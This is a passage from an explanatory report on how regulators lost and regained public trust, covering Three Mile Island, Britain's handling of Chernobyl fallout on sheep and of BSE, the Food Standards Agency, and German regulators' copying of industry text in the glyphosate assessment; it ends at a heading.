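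At 12:30 p.m. Thornburgh changed the advice again and recommended that pregnant women and preschool children leave the area within five miles of the plant. Within a few hours, residents had heard that they might have to evacuate, that they should stay inside, and that some of them should leave. The helicopter reading was accurate, and the company had not misled anyone about it. NRC staff had misunderstood it, so better instruments would not have prevented the mistake.

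Far more people left than the governor had advised to leave. His advice applied to about 5,000 people, according to the chronology. *Research Information Letter # 82* (Budnitz, 1980) summarises a telephone survey of about 1,500 households that the NRC commissioned for July and August 1979. The survey estimated that about 144,000 people left, or 39% of everyone living within 15 miles, and that they stayed away for five days on average.

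Dohrenwend, Dohrenwend and colleagues (1979), in *Technical Staff Analysis Report on Behavioral Effects*, a study for the presidential commission, estimated that 52% of people within 20 miles left, and 48% among families with no preschool child. Fewer than 5% of those who left had gone before Friday, and about 60% went that day. Most of them stayed while officials were reassuring them and left once the governor showed that he was worried. They seem to have listened to officials and added a margin of safety, though some families may have left because they distrusted the authorities.

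The commission later found that Metropolitan Edison had by then lost credibility with state and local officials and with journalists. On Friday the company's vice-president, Jack Herbein, told reporters that he did not see why the company had to tell them everything it did. The White House and Thornburgh informally agreed to divide the job of informing the public. Harold Denton, who headed the NRC's reactor regulation office and arrived at the plant that afternoon, would make all statements from the site about the reactor. Only the governor's office would comment on evacuation, and the White House would speak for the federal relief effort.

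The arrangement replaced the company as the source of public information with an engineer from the regulator, who had his own staff on the site. The commission credited it with bringing some order to the chaos but found two drawbacks. Nobody had the job of collecting and publishing radiation readings from outside the plant, the information residents most needed. The plan also gave the company no role in informing the public, although it still knew the plant best.

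Having one spokesman at the site did not stop other officials from talking either. On Saturday, staff at NRC headquarters feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, and the story reached the news agencies while Denton was telling people that there was no immediate danger. Denton was right, because the staff had wrongly assumed that oxygen was building up in the reactor, but residents had two conflicting accounts from the NRC that night.

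### What happened to trust near the plant

Within weeks, several researchers at nearby colleges began surveying residents, mostly at their own expense, and Dohrenwend and colleagues based their study on this work. The study used three separate samples of household heads living within 20 miles of the plant: 50 people in April, 54 in May, and 380 from July to early September. One of its measures was distrust of authorities, on a scale of 1 (complete trust) to 2 (uncertainty) to 3 (total distrust).

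Distress faded quickly. In April, 26% of respondents showed severe demoralisation, meaning they scored above the average for clients of community mental health centres, most of whom had chronic mental disorders. From May onwards the figure was 15% or lower. People also became less worried about their physical health. Distrust lasted longer. It was high in April and fell in May, but was still above 2 in the summer, when most people had calmed down, so continuing fear can't fully explain it.

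The size and timing of the fall are much less certain. Dohrenwend and colleagues call the decline after April very gradual in one passage and describe a sharp drop followed by a plateau in another. Samples of 50 and 54 are too small to show which description is right. The 26% with severe demoralisation in April were 13 people, so a few different answers would have changed the result.

The surveys also differed in method and in who responded. Respondents in April and May filled in questionnaires by post, while those in the summer answered by telephone. People may express less distrust to an interviewer than on paper. Nearly half of the April sample had finished college, compared with just over 15% of the summer sample. About a third of the summer sample lived within five miles of the plant, compared with 16% in April. The researchers adjusted for education, distance and similar characteristics,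 but they could not adjust for the switch from post to telephone because it coincided with the change of date.

Nobody had measured trust in these communities before the accident, so the study can't show how much of the distrust was new. The best substitute is a comparison between mothers of young children near the plant and 328 such mothers around Wilkes-Barre, about 90 miles away. The mothers near the plant were significantly more distrustful. Since both groups had seen the same national news, the difference suggests that living through the accident increased distrust, unless the two areas already differed beforehand.

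The most serious limitation for judging trust in regulators is that the scale combined federal officials, state officials and utility companies in one score. If distrust of the company had risen from 2.2 to 2.6 while distrust of government fell from 2.4 to 2.0, a scale that weighted the two equally would have shown 2.3 both times. A resident who strongly distrusted Metropolitan Edison but trusted Denton could get the same score as one who mildly distrusted everyone involved.

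Dohrenwend and colleagues interviewed 305 workers at Three Mile Island and 258 at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania nuclear plant. Both groups, like the public, expressed considerable distrust of federal and state authorities, but unlike the public they generally trusted the utilities. The workers depended on those companies for their living and knew them from the inside, so there was no reason to expect residents to share that trust.

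### Separating the regulator from the company

The most useful survey on this point is Field Research Corporation's *Public Opinion in Pennsylvania Toward the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1980), which was paid for by Metropolitan Edison and its parent, General Public Utilities. Field Research polled 2,033 adults by telephone in June 1980, fifteen months after the accident. Interviewers asked how reliable people found various sources of information on nuclear power, with separate questions about the NRC and the company. The table gives results for people living about 5 to 25 miles from the plant and for the rest of Pennsylvania.

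| Source of information | 5–25 miles: very reliable | 5–25 miles: not too reliable | Rest of state: very reliable | Rest of state: not too reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists from the nuclear industry | 47% | 11% | 51% | 8% |
| Scientists from universities and independent laboratories | 44% | 6% | 49% | 6% |
| NRC | 32% | 16% | 31% | 15% |
| State and local agencies and officials | 9% | 32% | 9% | 37% |
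| Metropolitan Edison officials | 6% | 50% | 12% | 36% |

People near the plant rated the company much worse than other Pennsylvanians did, but the two groups rated the NRC almost exactly the same. If the accident had discredited the regulator along with the company, the NRC's ratings would probably have been lower near the plant too. The company commissioned the poll, but it had no obvious reason to want results that made it look worse than its regulator, so its sponsorship gives little reason to doubt this comparison.

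Trust in the NRC may have fallen equally everywhere, since the whole state had followed the accident in the news, and the poll would not show this. Only 41% of the usable telephone numbers led to an interview. The questions were also about information on nuclear power in general, not what each body had said during the accident, so they came closer to measuring expertise than candour. That may be why nuclear industry scientists did so well even though their industry had just had the accident.

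It may also explain why state and local officials rated poorly. Scranton had corrected the company's story within hours, while the NRC's inspectors had told the public that the core was in good shape when half of it had melted. If each false statement simply reduced trust in whoever made it, the NRC would have rated below the state. But the question covered all state and local agencies together, and residents may have thought that none of them knew much about reactors. The answers therefore don't show whether the correction helped Scranton.

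The same poll did not separate anger at the company from anger at the regulator. Half of those living 5 to 25 miles away, and 47% in the rest of the state, remembered being angry at "the officials or other people". The officials could have been Scranton, Hendrie or the managers of Metropolitan Edison. Confusion was more common, at 72% and 63%.

National polls taken soon after the accident also show more anger at the company than at the regulator. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, published a review of more than forty polls from the nine months after the accident. In one, 44% of Americans rated the NRC's performance positively and 41% negatively, a poor result for a safety agency. In another, 47% thought the government had handled the situation as well as possible. But majorities consistently believed that Metropolitan Edison had concealed the danger.

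The same review tracked opinion on nuclear power itself. Before the accident, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 percentage points in Harris polls. The lead fell to one point just afterwards, recovered to 19 by August, and disappeared around the time the presidential commission published its report in October. By January 1980 it was back to 12. The partial recovery is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the asymmetry principle, though these polls measured trust in a technology, not in its regulators. The reviewer suggested that people interpreted the accident according to their existing attitudes. Supporters could point out that nobody had been hurt, and opponents could reply that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

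### The years after, and the NRC today

Residents had more reasons to judge the NRC after Denton left. The company wanted to restart the undamaged reactor, and the NRC had to decide whether the company's management was fit to run it. In May 1979, Harold Hartman, a former control room operator, had told NRC investigators that the company falsified its records of leaks from the damaged reactor's cooling system in the months before the accident. According to the chronology, the investigators did not follow up his allegation or report it to the commissioners. The Justice Department brought charges in 1983, and the company pleaded guilty to one count and no contest to six others.

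In May 1982, three years after the accident, voters in three nearby counties opposed the restart by two to one in a non-binding referendum. In January 1984, after giving the public one day's notice, the NRC's commissioners voted three to two to treat the company's integrity separately from the restart. That June, the agency released transcripts of its closed meetings from 1981 to 1983, but only after the *Philadelphia Inquirer* requested them. The chronology, which was compiled by opponents, describes the transcripts as showing a strong commitment to restarting the reactor and disdain for the public's views. In May 1985 the commissioners approved the restart by four votes to one, and police arrested 79 residents at the plant's gate.

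The referendum measured opposition to a reactor, and many who voted against it may have trusted the NRC while distrusting the company. Still, the restart dispute was more directly about the NRC's candour and independence than the accident had been. In March 1979 the NRC mostly did not know what was happening, but by 1984 it had plenty of time and information, and its critics were accusing it of siding with the company.

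The argument over the NRC's independence has since shifted to its relationship with the White House. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the agency to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. Supporters of the order blame the NRC for years of delay over remote risks, while critics see a return of the dual mandate. The following month Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause and had broken the law. Constellation, which by then owned the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, had a plan before the agency to reopen it after its closure in 2019.

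## Britain's farm ministry: sheep after Chernobyl, and mad cow disease

Unlike officials at Three Mile Island, who first went wrong by trusting a company, Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) made its mistakes mostly by itself. Relying on its own scientists and advisers, it twice told the public that a hazard was slight or would soon pass, and both times it had to reverse itself. Fallout from Chernobyl affected sheep farmers in a few upland areas, where researchers could interview many of them at length, while mad cow disease affected anyone who ate beef. Throughout both episodes, MAFF was responsible for promoting farming and the food industry as well as protecting people from unsafe food.

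### A ban that was supposed to last three weeks

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. In early May, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the passing cloud onto the hills of Britain. Scientists and political leaders immediately dismissed the effects as negligible, according to Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), a study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, north-west England.

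*The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that on 13 May the ministry found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) The government was supposed to act at 1,000, but it waited more than five weeks, until 20 June, before banning the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales. Officials said the ban would last three weeks.

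The scientists correctly calculated how fast lambs lose caesium, but wrongly assumed that the lambs would take in no more. A lamb gets rid of half the caesium in its body about every 12 days, so without further intake, one at 1,500 becquerels would fall below the limit in about a week, and one at 3,300 in three weeks. The scientists had studied lowland clay soils, where caesium binds to minerals and stays out of new grass. Upland soils are acid and peaty, and caesium remains chemically mobile in them. Roots took it up, and the lambs ate it again in fresh grass.

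On 24 July the government made the ban indefinite. Nisbet counts more than 9,000 farms and 4 million sheep, about a fifth of the British flock, under restriction at the start, while Wynne puts the number of farms at over 4,000. Officials had forecast that the ban would last three weeks, but the last restrictions ended 26 years later, on 1 June 2012.

The mistake was probably easier to make in 1986 than it seems now. *Thirty years after the Chernobyl accident* (2016) lists the long-term availability of caesium to plants among the subjects that scientists came to understand much better because of the accident. Some ecologists, however, told Wynne that they had known about the problem and warned the government, but that it ignored them because physicists' ways of thinking dominated its advice. Wynne thought the question of who had known what was extremely complex, and left it open.

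The controls protected consumers. From August 1986 farmers could sell contaminated sheep if inspectors marked them with paint, and nobody could slaughter a marked animal until it passed a new test. In 1989 officials checked more than 11,000 carcasses from the restricted areas and found none above the limit, according to Nisbet. But many farmers stopped believing the people who ran the controls.

### What the farmers knew

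Hill farmers sell their lambs in late summer and autumn, before the grass in the valleys runs out. A three-week ban in June therefore cost them little, but an indefinite one threatened them with ruin. Scientists still expected caesium levels to fall soon and advised farmers to hold on to their animals. Farmers who did so ran short of grass, found that the lambs still failed the test, and lost their compensation because they had not sold in time. Those who sold marked sheep got very low prices. Many lowland farmers bought these sheep, waited for the caesium to clear and resold them at a large profit.

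Some official advice showed little knowledge of hill farming. Officials suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures, but one farmer said these would be "reduced to a desert in days". Another farmer heard an official mention straw as feed and told interviewers that no sheep would even look at it.

The best-known example is an experiment with bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it on fenced plots of hillside and compared the sheep there with sheep on untreated plots. Farmers warned that animals used to roaming open fells would lose condition behind fences and spoil the results. The scientists went ahead and later quietly abandoned the work, for the reasons the farmers had given, according to Wynne. In a paper Wynne cites in his notes, the scientists acknowledged that the sheep had lost weight but suggested that the bentonite might have caused it,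 which makes it less certain that the farmers were right.

Farmers also saw how uncertain the measurements were. One described a day when 13 or 14 of his sheep failed the test, and the inspector retested them and got the number down to three. Repeating a reading is sensible when the instrument has to be held against a restless animal, but officials spoke in public as if the measurements were certain.

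The scientists never admitted their mistake, which seems to have angered farmers most. This fits the experiments in which people lost much less trust in nuclear managers who admitted a wrong judgement than in managers who hid one. It also fits farmers' view of the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology's scientists at nearby Merlewood, whom they considered better listeners than government scientists and more open about uncertainty. The institute produced the first national map of the fallout, which *The Guardian* printed in July 1986 despite pressure on the laboratory's director not to publish it.

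### Windscale and the source of the caesium

Within three months the restricted area in Cumbria had shrunk from about 500 farms to a crescent of 150 farms. Sellafield, a huge nuclear complex on the coast formerly called Windscale, was close to the crescent, almost at its centre. In 1957 a reactor there had caught fire and burned for days, spreading iodine and caesium over much the same hills.

Windscale was then a state enterprise that made plutonium for weapons, so the operator and the government had the same interests, and they kept details of the fire secret. Farmers nearby had to pour away contaminated milk for several weeks. The fuller extent of the cover-up became public only after 1987. In 1990 a television programme revealed that the reactor had been releasing radioactivity from damaged fuel for some time before the fire. The authorities could therefore conveniently blame the fire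 for any contamination people found.

After Chernobyl, many farmers suspected that the caesium on their land came from Sellafield. Government scientists firmly denied this, saying that the ratio of caesium isotopes in the deposits was Chernobyl's "fingerprint". Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so older material contains relatively less of it. Fresh fallout from Chernobyl had about two parts of caesium-137 to one of caesium-134, while material from Sellafield had about ten to one.

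They later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. A fingerprint of fresh fallout shows that some is present, but it doesn't rule out older caesium underneath. The farmers were therefore right that some of the contamination predated Chernobyl, though this doesn't make Sellafield the main source.

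The ministry had also asserted that the fells had no significant contamination before 1986. When farmers asked for the measurements, it first referred them to a document containing only later data, then to figures that included earlier measurements for the coastal plain but not for the fell tops. Nisbet writes that nobody had taken measurements on the nearby uplands. The farmers concluded that the ministry was either hiding data or had made its claim without measuring.

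Wynne's interviewers asked sceptical farmers why they did not believe the scientists about Sellafield, and many replied by talking about the 1957 Windscale fire. The interviewers did not at first recognise this as an answer. One farmer said the authorities "kept things under wraps" and that the fire might have been much more serious than they had admitted. Other farmers pointed out that the same experts had just said that Chernobyl would have no effect and then, with equal confidence, that the ban would be short.

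An official inquiry into childhood leukaemia near Sellafield also relied on figures from the plant's operators. The inquiry, led by Sir Douglas Black in the early 1980s, confirmed that there were more cases than expected but did not establish the cause. It later emerged that the operators had misled the inquiry, perhaps unintentionally, about how much radioactivity they had released in earlier years.

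### How far the interviews can be trusted

Wynne's team held more than 50 interviews, each lasting one to two hours, with farmers, farmers' wives, ministry officials, scientists and others. Peter and Jean Williams conducted most of them, and Wynne attended about 12. The team taped the conversations, returned to some people to see whether their views had changed, and watched public meetings and livestock markets.

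This method uncovered opinions that a poll would probably have missed. Many farmers had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and these farmers would not voice their suspicions to reporters. Wynne thought an attitude survey might have recorded them as "don't knows".

The interviews do not show how common each opinion was. The article often refers to "many" or "most" farmers without giving numbers, and it gives no sign that the researchers chose interviewees at random. Wynne argues that distrust had been building quietly for decades, although the farmers had not protested openly in 1957 and had largely kept out of the 1977 public inquiry into Sellafield's expansion. But the researchers interviewed no one before the forecast failed, and that failure may instead have led farmers to reinterpret the events of 1957. Some may also have had recent news in mind, since details of the cover-up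 were emerging around the time of the research. Interviews in Wales, where the same forecast failed but no reactor had burned, would have helped separate these explanations.

The biologist Lewis Wolpert attacked the study in a book review, Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* (1996). He asked whether it described much more than a typical dispute with a local authority, and why nobody had interviewed any scientists. Wynne's notes show that the team did interview scientists, but Wolpert had some reason to complain, because the article quotes farmers at length and scientists hardly at all. His first question is harder to answer, since people will resent any remote authority that gives costly and mistaken orders. Cumbria is distinctive because farmers there used an episode from 29 years earlier to judge a new claim about isotopes.

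Nisbet, a radiation specialist who helped run talks with the farmers in 1997, writes that farmers later helped the monitoring teams, discussed the readings with them and came to trust local officials and visiting scientists, but still deeply mistrusted central government. Nisbet relies partly on Wynne's work, so this is not fully independent confirmation, but it suggests that farmers distinguished between official bodies and judged each by how it had treated them.

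### Mad cow disease and the campaign of reassurance

In November 1986, five months after the sheep ban began, scientists identified a new and fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), which newspapers called mad cow disease. Cattle caught it from feed containing meat and bone meal. Many scientists believed that it came from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that had never been known to harm people, so the risk to humans seemed remote. The government still took precautions, including banning certain cattle offal from human food.

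On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably spread to people as a new and fatal brain disease, variant CJD. By Nisbet's count, 178 people died of it after eating infected beef, and more than four million cattle were slaughtered to contain the outbreak.

A new government set up a public inquiry in January 1998. According to the BSE Inquiry (2000), its task was to examine the official response up to the day of the announcement and judge it by what people knew at the time. Lord Phillips, a senior judge, chaired the inquiry, and he and two colleagues reported in October 2000.

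The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) found that the government had not lied. It sincerely believed that the risk to humans was remote, and it was "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction". The inquiry called the resulting campaign of reassurance a mistake. According to a passage quoted in The Independent, officials felt "in their heart of hearts" that humans would never be harmed. Many people who could see objectively that there might be a risk felt the same.

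Officials were less certain in private than they sounded in public. The agriculture minister, Nick Brown, told Parliament that ministers had known since February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about a possible link with human health, but had not told the public (Hansard, 2001). He quoted the Phillips inquiry, which said the object of the policy on presenting BSE to the public "was sedation". Brown was criticising a government run by his political opponents, but he said he was keeping to the inquiry's findings.

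The secrecy was selective. The BSE Inquiry found that the government did not hide the growing scientific evidence that BSE might not behave like scrapie, but failed to tell the public that this evidence changed how likely a danger to humans seemed. Ministers repeated the same message year after year, so shoppers who relied on them would not have learned of the change, although they could have followed it in scientific journals.

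Officials believed that beef was safe as long as slaughterhouses removed the most dangerous parts of the animal. Some public statements called beef safe without mentioning this condition, which gave the impression that BSE could not infect people at all. Phillips found that this impression was a significant factor in the public's sense of betrayal in 1996.

The condition was not fully met, either. Brown told Parliament that the authorities had not enforced the protective measures with enough vigour. One reason was that the government had not told even the people enforcing the rules that BSE might endanger humans. An inspector who thinks a rule guards against an imaginary danger has little reason to check every carcass. By withholding its doubts, the government therefore probably made beef more dangerous, as well as making the public angrier when the truth came out.

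The ministry also kept its data from outsiders who could have checked its forecasts. Roy Anderson, a leading epidemiologist, told the inquiry that the ministry's veterinary laboratory had refused his team access to its BSE database several times between 1989 and 1991. He accused its staff of a secretive and "amateur" approach that had delayed the response by six years, according to Times Higher Education's *'Too secret...too late'*. Anderson was not a neutral witness, since the laboratory had shut him out. But The Independent reported that when he got the data several years later, he showed that poor enforcement of the rules on cattle feed had affected the epidemic.

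Foreign buyers also received too little warning. Speakers at a meeting reported by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2001) described anger in France that Britain had kept exporting meat and bone meal after identifying it as a possible carrier of BSE. The exports were legal and not intended for cattle, but the speakers thought Britain should have given plainer warnings.

The claim that beef was safe came from the government, so none of this was mainly a case of officials repeating a company's claims. The ministry's own laboratory held the data, expert committees advised on the risk, and ministers and officials chose what to say. Naming the source of a claim, as Scranton did at Three Mile Island, would therefore have made little difference here. The public needed to know how uncertain the officials were, and scientists such as Anderson needed the data.

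### One ministry with two jobs

The European Environment Agency, in its history of the case, blames a "fundamental tension" between the ministry's two duties. It says the ministry failed at both because they contradicted each other. Davies, in *Food Safety and Standards in the UK*, also considers the lack of separation between these duties the fundamental problem.

Phillips was more cautious. His inquiry found that the ministry did not have a policy of favouring producers over consumers. Many people accused the chief veterinary officer, Keith Meldrum, of favouring producers, but the inquiry was satisfied that whenever he saw a significant risk to human health, he put it before the interests of the livestock industry.

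These judgements are compatible, because a dual mandate can affect what honest officials regard as a significant risk. A scientist who had advised ministers on BSE wrote in Times Higher Education's *'Too secret...too late'* that civil servants knew from the beginning how easily Britain could lose its beef industry. If they had destroyed it in the 1980s and BSE had then proved harmless to people, they would have been blamed. The adviser thought the ministry had been too optimistic and too inclined to take a "soft" line with industry. Officials with no responsibility for beef sales would have had less reason to wait for stronger evidence.

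The effect on information is easier to show than the effect on safety rules. Phillips criticised early restrictions on information about BSE, which he attributed partly to concern for the export market. Critics who believe the ministry deliberately sacrificed consumers go beyond his findings. The mandate also did not make all producers trust the ministry, though it was supposed to help them. Many farmers in Cumbria believed the ministry was part of a government plot against hill farming.

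### How much trust was lost

In 2001 the government admitted "a significant loss of public confidence" in how the state handled food safety and attributed it largely to BSE, in a response quoted in Farmers Weekly's *BSE report sparks openness pledge*. Governments seldom volunteer such admissions, although this one could blame its predecessors. The admission is a political judgement and gives no figures for trust in the ministry before and after March 1996.

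It also doesn't separate the effect of the false reassurance from the effect of the disease. Even a candid ministry would have had to tell people in 1996 that beef they had already eaten might kill them. Outbreaks of salmonella and *E. coli* had also damaged confidence in British food, and people were already arguing about genetically modified food by the time of the government's admission.

Polls about government in general are a poor guide to trust in a particular regulator. In 2024, 45% of people in the British Social Attitudes survey said they "almost never" trusted governments of any party to put the nation's needs first, which the Food Standards Agency's *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System* describes as a record low for trust. Trust in government was therefore even lower than in the years after BSE, yet most people who knew something about the agency said they trusted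 it.

### The Food Standards Agency

The government created the Food Standards Agency (FSA) in 2000, before the Phillips inquiry reported, to take over responsibility for food safety. Brown told Parliament that the agency was independent, that its main objective was to protect consumers, and that it published its advice to ministers and held its board meetings in public. Because the reform addressed the dual mandate and the secrecy together, it is hard to say which change mattered more. Just Food reported that on the day the inquiry's report came out, the agency's chairman, Sir John Krebs, promised that it would never withhold vital information about food risks.

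The agency did not always meet its own standard. *BSE in the UK* examines how the agency dealt with the possibility that sheep had BSE. It appeared committed to openness and to discussing uncertainty, but it did not make fully clear the assumptions and value judgements behind its advice. Publishing many documents does not necessarily show readers how a regulator got from the evidence to its recommendation.

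It also inherited the controls on sheep affected by Chernobyl. In the summers of 2010 and 2011 it had sheep monitored just after they came off the hills, when caesium levels were highest. It then calculated the dose to people who ate a lot of the meat. The highest estimate was 0.21 millisieverts a year, about a fifth of the usual limit for members of the public. Officials met farmers, published the assessment and consulted for 12 weeks before lifting the controls. According to Nisbet, the agency received no adverse comments from consumers, though some people thought it could have explained more clearly how becquerels relate to risk. The agency's task was easier than MAFF's in 1986, because it had years of measurements and was announcing good news.

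The best recent figures come from the agency's own survey, described in *Food and You 2 Annual Report* (Shillitoe, Clifford and Jenkins, 2026). The survey began in 2020 and covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The table shows the share of respondents who trusted the agency to do its job and the share who were confident that it was committed to communicating openly about food risks.

| Survey period | Trust the agency | Confident it communicates openly |
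|---|---|---|
| Nov 2020 – Jan 2021 | 78% | 79% |
| Oct 2022 – Jan 2023 | 78% | 79% |
| Apr – Jul 2023 | 69% | 72% |
| Oct 2023 – Jan 2024 | 72% | 72% |
| Apr – Jul 2024 | 69% | 70% |
| Oct 2024 – Feb 2025 | 78% | 77% |
| May – Aug 2025 | 79% | 78% |

Active distrust never rose above 2%. When trust fell, people mostly moved to saying that they neither trusted nor distrusted the agency.

These scores are high, but only respondents who knew at least a little about the agency were asked whether they trusted it. They made up 58% of respondents in 2025, so about 46% of the whole sample both knew something about the agency and trusted it. Interviewing methods also affect the scores. The Food Standards Agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker* (2025), a separate survey that the agency also commissioned, found trust at 61% in April 2025 and 66% in May, well below the 79% in the table.

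Trust in the Food Standards Agency fell in 2023, although there was no food scandal on the scale of BSE. Researchers at the agency and the polling company Ipsos point to heavy news coverage of government misconduct at the time. Confidence in the food supply chain fell too. Both were low again just before the general election of July 2024 and had recovered by the following winter, under a new government. The researchers could not prove that politics caused these changes, but the timing suggests that trust in even an independent regulator depends partly on what politicians do, as well as on its own conduct.

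The same researchers call the agency's creation an important example of how trust can be restored. However, the agency commissioned their work. The agency's current series also starts 20 years after it opened, so the figures cannot show whether or when trust recovered after 1996. They show that a regulator founded after public confidence collapsed can have the trust of most people who know about it.

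Several other things could have produced a recovery. Supermarkets gained more control over their suppliers at the same time, and one study that the researchers cite credits both them and the agency with giving people a new basis for trusting food. Officials also brought the cattle disease under control. Brown told Parliament in 2001 that he could not predict how many people would die, but the epidemic that many had feared did not come. People also stop thinking about food scares fairly quickly. After supermarkets were found to be selling horse meat as beef in 2013, only 5% of people in one of the agency's surveys named horse meat as a concern without prompting, and two surveys later only 1% did. By 2025, even 30-year-olds answering questions about the agency were too young to remember the government's announcement that BSE had probably spread to people.

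## Genetically modified crops and glyphosate: company studies inside official assessments

Regulators of food and pesticides rely on company information even when there has been no accident. The best-documented dispute over this reliance concerns glyphosate, a weedkiller that farmers use with many genetically modified (GM) crops. These crops carry a gene that lets them survive the chemical, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Monsanto developed glyphosate, sold it as Roundup and also sold much of the GM seed. The German company Bayer later bought Monsanto.

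### Why companies test their own products

A manufacturer that wants to sell a pesticide in the European Union must carry out a prescribed set of tests at its own expense. It summarises the results in a dossier and adds the relevant published research. One member state then drafts an assessment, which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews with experts from the other countries. The authorities do no experiments of their own, according to *Glyphosate assessment*, a 2017 press release from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR). EFSA assesses GM crops in much the same way. Silano and Silano note that its evaluations rest essentially on studies that applicants produce and pay for, and that some citizens disapprove of this.

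Cost is the main reason for the arrangement. The EU had approved more than 450 other pesticide ingredients by the time of the glyphosate dispute, and Jose Tarazona, who headed EFSA's pesticide unit, put the industry studies at several hundred thousand pages. If public laboratories did this work, the state would also pay to test many products that never reached the shops. The arrangement also leaves the company with the burden of proof and much of the liability for bad data. A government that had run the tests would share the blame if a product proved harmful, and might be slow to admit the harm.

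Companies' laboratories must follow international test guidelines and a code called Good Laboratory Practice, which governs how staff plan, record and archive a study. American regulators introduced the code in the late 1970s after discovering widespread fraud in safety testing.

The code makes it hard to invent a result, but a company can still choose a design that is likely to miss a harm, or read an ambiguous result in its own favour. The code also affects how regulators weigh company studies against academic ones. Many regulators grade studies on a scale that Hans-Joachim Klimisch, an employee of the chemical company BASF, published with colleagues in 1997. A study can earn the top grade, "reliable without restriction", only if the laboratory followed the code. University researchers usually don't, so in practice the top grade goes to industry studies. Defenders of the scale can answer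 that inspectors can audit a company laboratory's records much more easily than a professor's notebooks. But companies kept most of these studies confidential, so outside scientists had to take the regulator's word that the audit was good.

### The German report

Germany drafted the assessment when glyphosate's European approval came up for renewal. The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) wrote the chapters on human health, and the German Environment Agency (UBA) wrote a separate review of published research on environmental harm. The Glyphosate Task Force, a group of pesticide companies that included Monsanto, had applied for the renewal.

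In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". BfR declared that month that it was not carcinogenic. Two months later an article in *The Guardian* suggested that the companies had written much of BfR's evaluation. Germany's agriculture ministry, which oversees BfR, told parliament that the chapters on the scientific literature "contained only assessments written by BfR staff". The accusation then disappeared from public debate for more than two years.

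The ministry's statement was false. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden (2019), in *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste*, compared the German report with the companies' application. They used the program WCopyfind to find matching passages, then read each match to decide whether BfR had presented someone else's text as its own. They did not count a copied passage as plagiarism if BfR had said where it came from, or if it was a study's abstract with the source given.

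| Part of the German report | Text copied from the application | Text classed as plagiarism |
|---|---|---|
| Health: companies' own studies (BfR) | 81.4% | 0% |
| Health: published studies (BfR) | 72.8% | 50.1% |
| Environment: published studies (UBA) | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The highest figure in the table, for company studies, is the least damaging because BfR reproduced the companies' descriptions of their own studies and added its comments in italics, as it had announced it would. It gave no such warning for the published studies, where half the text was plagiarised. The plagiarised text there made up about a tenth of the whole health volume, because most of the volume dealt with company studies. News coverage tended to omit these distinctions. Grobe (2019), in *Researchers accuse German authority of plagiarism in glyphosate review*, wrote that regulators had based their decision on an assessment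 "plagiarised from industry reports".

BfR's report contained 58 Klimisch reliability gradings of published studies, and every one matched the companies' grading and remarks word for word. The companies had graded as unreliable every study in people that linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. Their application had labelled one critique as a Monsanto review and named its two authors. BfR kept the critique, removed the names and headed it "Additional comments".

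BfR copied from Monsanto much of the passage explaining how it had assessed the published literature, so the method it presented as its own was Monsanto's. The companies had written that their responses would follow some of the gradings. BfR changed this to say that its own comments would follow, but in 22 of 30 cases it copied the companies' comments without attribution.

This misled at least one expert. Eberhard Greiser, an epidemiologist who advised the German parliament in September 2015, accused BfR of an "obvious falsification of study contents". He apparently did not realise that the passages he attacked came from the companies. BfR therefore took the blame for the companies' errors.

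The study's sponsors and one of its authors had an interest in the outcome. Nine members of the European Parliament from the Socialist, Green and Left groups commissioned it, and according to Greens/EFA it came out the day before a parliamentary vote on stricter pesticide approval. Helmut Burtscher-Schaden worked for an Austrian environmental group and had made the same accusation in a book. However, he and Stefan Weber, a plagiarism researcher, published their raw data, and two outside experts checked samples of the tables. The amount of matching text is easy to verify, but their claim that BfR meant to deceive its readers is harder to establish, although the deletion of the names gives it some support.

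### BfR's defence

When newspapers covered the story in September 2017, BfR replied that regulators everywhere critically review passages from applications and then include them in their reports. It said it had deleted or replaced many statements that were wrong or scientifically weak. It saw no reason to rewrite the companies' study summaries when they were correct. EFSA took the same position, and later told a German broadcaster that its task was to review the manufacturer's assessment, "not to rewrite everything".

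BfR's argument has some merit, because rewording an accurate summary of a rat study takes time and doesn't make anyone safer. BfR was also right that such copying was common. In 2018 the same broadcaster, Bayerischer Rundfunk, examined 25 other European pesticide assessments and found unattributed copying in 15.

But a reader can't tell whether an official checked and accepted a passage or merely pasted it in. Quotation marks would have solved the problem with almost no effort. The defence is also weaker for gradings than for summaries, because a grading is the judgement that the public pays a regulator to make. BfR had named UBA among the authorities that followed the same procedure, but UBA worked from the same companies' application, described its own method and gave every study its own score.

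Officials also changed their argument during the dispute. Tarazona told the European Parliament that every relevant study carried a separate comment from the German authority, but he took his examples from the chapters on company studies, which were not in dispute. When a television reporter showed him a copied chapter without such comments, he said that the authorities' conclusions were in the summary volume and that this volume contained no copying. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden found that 11.4% of it matched the application. In May 2018 BfR's president, Andreas Hensel, argued that the standards for scientific publications did not apply to the reports because they were administrative documents.

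### Whether the copying affected the conclusion

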